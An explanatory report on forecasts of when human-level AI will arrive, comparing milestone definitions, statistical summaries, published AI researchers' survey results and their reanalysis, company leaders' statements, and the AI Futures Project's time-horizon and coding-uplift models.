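# When human-level AI will arrive, according to AI insiders, elites and the public

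## Timelines, milestones and the three groups

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually one that matches or exceeds people's across most kinds of work. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters, ministers and ordinary survey respondents all give such estimates, and some plan around them. The estimates are hard to compare because they may refer to different events, which can account for gaps of decades, and because people who name the same year may differ a good deal on how likely that date is.

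### One forecaster, several years

Nobody has enough evidence to say exactly which year human-level AI will arrive, so a full timeline is a probability distribution, which assigns chances to all future years and some chance to "never". For example, at the end of 2026 a forecaster might give a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2060.

If a journalist asks her for one year, she will probably say 2035. That is her median, the year by which she thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Her middle 80% runs from 2028 to 2060, a much wider range than most readers will infer from a single year, and she gives a one-in-ten chance to some date after 2060. The range is also lopsided, since her 10% mark is seven years before her median and her 90% mark is 25 years after it.

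Because of that long right-hand tail, she could honestly give other years. Her figures give nearly 6% a year between 2029 and 2035 and under 2% a year between 2036 and 2060, so her single most likely year (the mode) falls before 2035, perhaps around 2030. Her average (the mean) is later. If she centres the last tenth of her probability on 2080, the mean falls in the early 2040s. If she thinks AI might never reach human level, she has no mean. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short forum note from April 2026, makes this point about casual talk of "two-year timelines" and guesses that most people who talk this way mean the median.

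Newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of specialist forecasters, published a scenario called "AI 2027". The year in the title was roughly the group's most likely year (the mode), not its median. In early 2026 the Guardian, the Washington Post and others reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared its old mode with its new median, so part of the apparent delay was only the difference between the two statistics. It also admitted that it had not made its old medians easy to find.

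In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of those people, including the ones famous for early dates, hold wide distributions themselves. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He also suspects that many quarrels about timelines come from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. The invented forecaster's numbers support both "this could happen within two years", which someone worried about catastrophe will repeat, and "this probably won't happen before 2034", which someone tired of hype will repeat.

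Medians are still useful. If one group's median is 2035 and another's is 2060, the groups expect different things, even if their ranges overlap a lot. But a median summarizes a wide spread, so a year passing without human-level AI is only weak evidence against it.

### Four milestones

A forecast also needs to specify the event its date refers to. Four events recur in surveys and forecasts, and the table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

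| Milestone | What has to be true | Does it include physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across most cognitive work; exact wordings vary | Usually not |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build a machine that does the job better and more cheaply than people | Yes |
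| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more | Only as far as the change requires it |

AGI is the most loosely defined of the four. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser reports that the field achieved AGI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. That same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of the company's new model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive defined the term and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

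A usable forecast needs a definition of AGI, and definitions differ widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

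The forecasting site Metaculus defines human-level AI precisely, with four conditions, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds them both too strict and too lax. They require general robotic skill, which a machine could lack and still do every office job. But they don't require the ability to carry out long independent projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote work.

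Ord defends the vague term "AGI" by comparing it to a cloud around a distant peak. Hikers can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, even though no one will be able to say at which step they entered it. The term becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. This is a fair defence of forecasts from 2015, but new ones are harder to interpret, since a respondent who thinks AGI is already here and one who expects it in 2040 may agree about what today's systems can do.

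The wording of HLMI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of published researchers. Its respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same label for a weaker threshold, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so HLMI dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

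Full automation of labour comes from the same survey as HLMI, and as defined, the two are nearly the same event. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should outperform them at every occupation. Respondents nevertheless treat the two differently, a framing effect that belongs in the discussion of the researcher surveys. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents read the question as asking when machines will replace workers, despite its explicit instruction not to. It is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues also make it when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment.

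Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by AI's effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky coined the usual definition in 2016, and later modellers often quantified it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord defines it more loosely, as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Transformative AI is last in the table because it normally requires both ability and widespread use. But it could arrive before HLMI if AI automated research and remade the economy while human plumbers still outperformed every robot.

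Specialist forecasters often also predict when AI will reach narrower, earlier milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks an "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A forecast for that milestone does not directly predict when AI could do the work of nurses or electricians.

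### How agreement can look like disagreement

Suppose Ana, Ben and an economist all expect the same future. In 2031 a company has an internal AI system that can do any desk job, and in 2033 customers can buy it. By 2041 robots can do the manual jobs too, and by 2045 the change is clear in growth and employment figures. Ana is asked about AGI and says 2031, while Ben is asked about full automation and says 2041. The economist thinks the question is about the economy and says 2045.

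Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a computer scientist's "AGI by 2030" and an economist's "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right.

People disagree about how far apart the stages are, and no definition will settle the question. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has not yet learned the job, and puts the lag before senior-level competence at between six months and 20 years, depending on the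 occupation. Someone who expects a lag closer to 20 years will sound sceptical about AI even if they expect superintelligence to be built as soon as anyone else does.

### Short, medium and long

Because the evidence spans a decade, "short" and "long" need fixed meanings. In this report, a short timeline has a median within 10 years of the date of the forecast, a medium one has a median 10 to 30 years out, and a long one has a median more than 30 years out. For a forecast made at the end of 2026, a median up to 2036 is short and one after 2056 is long. The invented forecaster's timeline is short, even though she gives arrival after 2035 an even chance.

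Timelines are measured from the date of the forecast, so they can shorten without anyone changing their mind. A person who said 2050 in 2015 held a long timeline, but if that person still says 2050 today, the timeline is medium. To show that a group now expects human-level AI earlier than it used to, one has to compare the years it predicted rather than the time remaining.

In ordinary use, the meanings of "short" and "long" have shifted much further. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes the debate before ChatGPT in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). The "short" camp said very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, so people should start preparing. The "long" camp saw no sign of it arriving in the next 30 years and thought preparing for it was a waste of effort. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to defend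 the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

By 2025, many people who still called their timelines long were saying 10 to 20 years, so the same range has been called both short and long. Forethought's essay uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of a long-timelines thinker. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which is a medium timeline by the fixed definitions above.

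Opinion also swings within the longer drift, so the same people may answer a survey quite differently a few months apart. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, very early dates became fashionable around the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Scepticism returned later that year, but in early 2026 many experts swung back and began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

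The drift Toner describes took place among people who follow AI closely. Separate evidence is needed on officials, executives and voters to tell whether each group shifted too.

### Insiders, elites and the public

Insiders are people who build or study AI for a living: the leaders and staff of AI companies, published researchers, and specialist forecasters. They know the technology best, but they are not a neutral sample. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also need to raise money and chose their careers partly because they believed in AI. Academic researchers have less commercial interest in promoting AI, but being good at publishing research on one kind of algorithm does not make them good at predicting the progress of a whole field.

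Elites are people with political, economic or institutional power who do not build AI, such as officials, executives in other industries, investors and senior policy professionals. The public is everyone else, which in practice means the adults polling firms reach.

Some people do not fit neatly into one group. The head of an AI company belongs to the business elite but counts as an insider here, because that person has an insider's knowledge and incentives. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, fit none of the three groups, since most of them neither work on AI nor hold power. They are most useful as a comparison. A panel of "experts" can also mix groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists and industry leaders, but also economists and policy researchers, so its figures combine the views of insiders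 with those of people closer to the elite.

The groups also talk to each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", testified before a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 (AI Futures Project, 2026). If senators later name earlier dates, they may be repeating what an insider told them. Their agreement would then add little independent evidence about when AI will arrive, though it would still be evidence of what people in power believe.

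### Stated and revealed views

A stated view is the date or probability a person gives when asked. A revealed view is the expectation that would best explain what the person buys, builds, saves or legislates. If an executive tells a conference that AI will do all office work by 2030, then signs a 15-year lease on a new headquarters, the revealed view is later than the stated one. People risk more by acting on a view than by stating it, which is why Sarma and colleagues treat capital spending on AI as a set of informed bets, and why some economists look for investors' timelines in bond prices. Bets between individuals can also reveal views. *Updating my AI timelines* describes how its writer had offered wagers to people with short timelines before moving towards their view. But actions can have other explanations. A company may build data centres because it expects good profits from AI well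 short of human level, and a household may go on saving for retirement because it has no better plan for either outcome. Hedging also makes actions harder to interpret. A government that gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 may sensibly prepare for 2028 while expecting a much later date, and Ord suspects that some people who work on AI risk have gone past hedging and act as though the early dates were the likely ones. In such cases the revealed view is earlier than the stated one.

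## Surveys of published AI researchers

AI researchers have been surveyed about when human-level AI will arrive since at least 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reported one of the best-known early polls, which ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (in Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense) by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Other teams later ran their own polls, including Baobao Zhang and colleagues in 2019. Because these polls used different respondents and definitions, comparing them can't show whether opinion has changed. That requires asking the same kind of people the same questions more than once.

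### Who answered

Katja Grace has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost identical questions each time. In 2016 and 2022, her team sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. According to the survey's *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs it, the team contacted around 20,000 people that year, which was everyone who had published at the six venues and whose contact details it could find. Of these, 2,778 took part, compared with 738 in 2022.

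The 2023 survey had a response rate of about 15%, somewhat lower than in 2016 and 2022 (about 17% in 2022). AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions on it, so the team kept the subject vague. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The team also paid respondents $50, sent many reminders, and tested the questions beforehand on people who explained their thinking aloud.

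The team showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation of labour. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two sets of answers must come from the questions rather than from differences between the groups.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace's team asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For full automation, the last interval was 50 years.) Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both kinds of question. For example, if she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she can answer "20 years" when asked about 50%, or "50%" when asked about 20 years.

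Grace and colleagues found that the half who named years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half who named probabilities put it 34 years away, twice as far. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 answers and found the same pattern. The median respondent who named years put the even chance 20 years away. The median respondent who named probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

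Forecasts for single occupations also differed depending on whether respondents were asked for probabilities or years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those asked for years, about 85% said machines would reach a 50% chance in 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which way of asking gives the more accurate forecast, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally. The survey's headline year for HLMI, 2047, combines a forecast of about 2040 from one question format with a forecast of about 2057 from the other.

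### How the dates moved

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, those years were 2037 and 2116. The table compares the years for a 50% chance across three waves of the survey.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
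| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Researchers' expectations about HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported from the first results of the 2022 survey that the expected wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059. Later corrections to the data and code changed the 2059 date to 2060.

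The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that interval, and governments began to talk about regulating AI. The four venues added in 2023 do not explain the change, since their researchers answered much like those from the original two. The mixture of question formats does not explain it either. Even the people who named probabilities in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years forecast by the combined 2022 sample. When Grace and colleagues compared only the people who named years, they found a shift too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001). The forecast date is therefore uncertain by a decade or more in either direction, but there is good evidence that researchers moved towards earlier dates.

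Forecasts for concrete tasks moved much less. The survey also covers 39 narrower abilities, such as folding laundry, building a payment-processing website or wiring a new house. For the 32 that appeared in identical form in both waves, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks comparable with 2016, respondents in the later surveys expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. Part of the difference arises because a task that people expect in five years can't come forward by 13. Still, 2023 seems to have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their judgement of what it would do next.

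By this report's definitions, respondents' HLMI timelines were long in 2016 and 2022 and medium (24 years) in 2023. Their timelines for full automation were still long (93 years).

The fourth wave took place in December 2024, with more than 1,000 respondents, and AI Impacts released the report in September 2026. The median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The 2023 respondents had expected this sooner, in 27 years, or about 2050.

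### Why two similar milestones are 69 years apart

Full automation ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or a little before, but the researchers' forecasts put it well after. The two are nearly the same event, and full automation is worded more loosely, because it only requires that somebody *could* build the machines.

In all three waves, respondents predicted that full automation would arrive more than 60 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it was not caused by how Grace and colleagues combined them. Among respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

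Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so researchers who expect a war or a ban on AI might have given later dates for full automation. This can hardly be the main reason, because on its own it could explain the drop from a 30% chance within 20 years to a 2% chance only if researchers thought such a disruption more than 90% likely.

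The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs, a category that includes their own, followed by jobs in science, healthcare and management. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who reads "every task" without any examples. Some respondents may also have answered when machines *will* replace workers rather than when they could. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

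Another part of the survey suggests that the 69 years do not reflect a considered belief. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within 30 years of HLMI arriving. This does not fit with a 69-year wait for machines that are merely better. Cost can't explain the wait either, since HLMI is by definition cheaper than human labour.

It is less clear which date deserves more trust. The respondents who dated full automation had first thought about particular jobs, which may have made them more realistic. But the HLMI date fits better with the researchers' other answers, including their estimates of progress in their own fields. Adamczewski finds that journalists and commentators report the HLMI date far more often, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

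### From individual answers to one curve

The published dates come from a curve that no respondent saw or drew. Each respondent typed three numbers, and Grace and colleagues turned these into a group forecast in three steps.

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. The curve gives that person's probability for every year, including years the survey never mentioned. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that often serves to model waiting times.
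2. For each future year, they took the average of all the respondents' probabilities.
3. They looked for the year in which this average reached 10%, 50% or any other level of interest.

Suppose that three researchers answer, and that their fitted curves give the following chances of HLMI.

| By the year | Kim | Lee | Mia | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 5% |
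| 2050 | 90% | 20% | 1% | 37% | 20% |
| 2075 | 98% | 50% | 5% | 51% | 50% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 15% | 65% | 80% |

Grace and colleagues would publish the mean column. The mean passes 20% shortly before 2035, almost entirely because of Kim's answers, but is still only 65% in 2100 because Mia's are low. The median column takes the middle answer in each row, which here is always Lee's, and rises from 20% in 2050 to 80% in 2100. Both columns reach 50% around 2075, so two analysts could agree on that year and still give very different advice to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2035.

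A few very distant answers distort the average of the years that people name. In the raw 2023 data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years. Averaging probabilities instead limits how much any one respondent can change the result, because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

The fitting step has its own problems. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but not usually through three. The original analysts chose the curve that minimised the squared error,

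(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where each p is the respondent's probability and each q is the curve's probability for the same year. This formula treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere. But moving someone from 50% to 55% hardly changes the forecast, while moving them from 95% to 100% turns a small doubt into none at all. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in 5,000. He recommends a different measure of error, the log loss, which penalises mistakes of this kind much more heavily.

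### The same answers, analysed differently

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and suggested a new summary, in which respondents give a 20% chance that full automation, of tasks or of occupations, becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it does by 2103.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
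| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for the even chance of full automation, where the published paper has 2116.)

He made two changes that affect these numbers. He pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, arguing that the two describe nearly the same thing and that giving two headline figures encourages people to pick the one they like. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. A third change, to curves flexible enough to pass through all three of each respondent's points, made little difference to the overall result, even though the gamma curves had fitted some respondents badly.

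Both important changes make the 20% year later, moving it from 2031 to 2048. Pooling adds the people who were asked about occupations, who gave later dates, and using the median gives less weight to the minority who, like Kim in the example, are confident that HLMI will come soon. The changes have opposite effects on the 80% year. Pooling makes it much later, but using the median keeps a sceptical minority from moving it centuries later, so the result is close to the original HLMI figure.

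Adamczewski is fairly confident about pooling but rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. The geometric mean of odds, another method that statisticians recommend, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and it hardly changes if the second person says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1%. But this method fails on this survey, because in nearly every year some respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and one such curve determines the combined result.

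The reanalysis shows that the survey's result depends heavily on decisions few readers know about, not that 2047 was a mistake. From the same survey, one writer can correctly report that AI researchers see an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, and another that they think it unlikely by 2048.

Adamczewski also wants summaries to show how widely the respondents disagree, which a single curve hides. The middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. On full automation, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, with few in between. The respondents seem unaware of how widely they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

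### What the researchers seem to rely on

Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. These estimates can be projected forward. If a field has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it needs another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI directly and far from the 93 years for full automation. Many of them may have made a similar rough calculation when they answered the HLMI question.

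If so, their evidence covers a short period, since the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. The projection also assumes a constant speed, but in 2023, 60% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

The researchers do not seem to be reasoning from a single trend such as the falling price of computing power. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Cheaper computing came out as the most important, with researcher effort and better algorithms at the bottom, but respondents thought all five had contributed substantially. (An unusual number answered exactly 0% or 100%, which makes the team suspect that some had misunderstood the question.)

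Recent events probably also influence the forecasts a good deal. The HLMI date moved by one year during six years of steady technical progress, then by 13 years during the period that included ChatGPT's launch. Experts who learned something new from ChatGPT were right to update, but people who follow a field closely should rarely need to change a forecast so much at once. Few respondents had studied the question in any depth, and only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

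### Who is missing

Because 85% of the people on the mailing list did not take part, the respondents might differ from their colleagues. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports other criticism, mostly of the survey's questions about human extinction and of its connections with effective altruism, a movement concerned about AI as a threat to humanity.

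AI Impacts has looked for signs of such bias and found little. In 2022 it varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, and response rates barely changed. In 2023 about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the survey's subject. The median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both among respondents who had thought little about the subject and in the whole sample. That last result is reassuring about the risk questions, but it does not rule out a bias in the dates, because someone can be excited about AI and expect it soon without worrying about extinction.

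The best evidence on how non-response affected the forecast dates comes from where researchers studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and those who responded expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the list.

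Only researchers who published at one of the chosen venues in the previous year receive an invitation. This excludes engineers who train the largest models at AI companies but publish nothing, although they may know more than most professors about what the next model can do.

### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues accept a more serious objection, that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill. They add that respondents may know little about non-technical factors that affect progress, such as investment and regulation.

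The survey's own results support the objection. Changing the format of the HLMI question moves the answer by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69. These effects are larger than any bias AI Impacts has found in who responds, so a higher response rate would do little to fix the problem. Many respondents apparently had no firm date in mind and produced one when asked. AI Impacts adds that the individual forecasts are so far apart that most must be quite inaccurate, although the errors could partly cancel out in the aggregate.

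A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team writes that such answers are valuable for what they reveal about how experts perceive risk, not for their predictive power. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This does not tell us when they expect human-level AI, since people can want a slowdown because of what AI is already doing or because of what they think is coming.

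AI Impacts still defends asking for dates. It argues that governments deciding whether to regulate AI already rely on some view of the future, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whichever official decides. The group recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful study. That seems right for the dates, but the comparison between waves is more reliable. The team used the same formats and almost the same wording each time, so any distortions these introduce should be about as large in 2023 as in 2022.

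## Forecasts by AI company leaders and specialist forecasters

The researchers in the 2023 survey saw an even chance of HLMI by 2047. The heads of the leading AI companies, and a few forecasters who follow them closely, give dates 15 to 20 years earlier. Part of the gap arises because these insiders usually mean AI that can do desk work, while HLMI includes physical work too. Much of the rest comes from the belief that progress could soon run faster than past trends suggest if AI can do much of the work of improving AI. Anyone who thinks this has already begun will expect the later milestones within a few years.

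### What company leaders have said

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, pointed out that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their original statements predict different things, some much more firmly than others.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. This is his preferred term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. In *Reflections*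 (January 2025), he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no year. That same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Big Technology podcast that AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, was probably three to five years away.

Only Hassabis's answer can be read as a median forecast. Amodei named an early year that he found plausible and Altman described a possibility, so neither man's statement gives the year by which he thought the milestone more likely than not. None of the three published a calculation that others could check.

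### From the length of a task to a date

The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations. Its original forecasting model starts from the "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. If its 80% horizon is one hour, it completes about four in five tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

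The forecast then takes four steps.

1. The forecasters estimate how quickly the time horizon doubles.
2. They choose the horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, the project's milestone for AI that can replace human software engineers.
3. They convert that horizon into "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and estimate when a leading company will have enough of it.
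4. They add feedback. As AI speeds up research, better algorithms arrive sooner, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI can do one-hour tasks today, and an Automated Coder must do tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours), the horizon has to double 11 times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table also includes the four-month doubling time that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo was using by April 2026.

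| Doubling time | Time needed for 11 doublings |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 6.3 years |
| 185 days | 5.6 years |
| 135 days | 4.1 years |
| 4 months | 3.7 years |

The choice of horizon matters less. If an Automated Coder needed a three-year horizon, the four-month trend would reach it only about six months later. Whether the doubling time stays constant can matter more than either. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all 11 doublings would take 27 months instead of 44.

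Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that these are "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep getting shorter. So in August 2026 the group added a second method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus one:

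months to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

Here U is the uplift today, A is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the time in months that uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U, 20 for A and 5 for D. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder would arrive in May 2028. It would arrive around November 2027 if D were 3.5, and in early 2030 if D were 10.

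The estimate of today's uplift is also uncertain. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while an earlier METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Using an uplift of 1.2 with Kokotajlo's other numbers makes the date a year later, May 2029.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found mildly encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters had needed to estimate fewer of the inputs themselves.

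### How the dates moved

When "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, put the other authors' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

The group's timelines lengthened over the rest of 2025. By December, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. That milestone comes before an intelligence explosion, so he had moved his dates back by at least a year. Greenblatt's August assessment shows why a forecaster might have done so. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have raised the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, even though companies had trained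 several much larger models.

The forecast dates then moved earlier three times in 2026. The table shows forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The last row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such an AI would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
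| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

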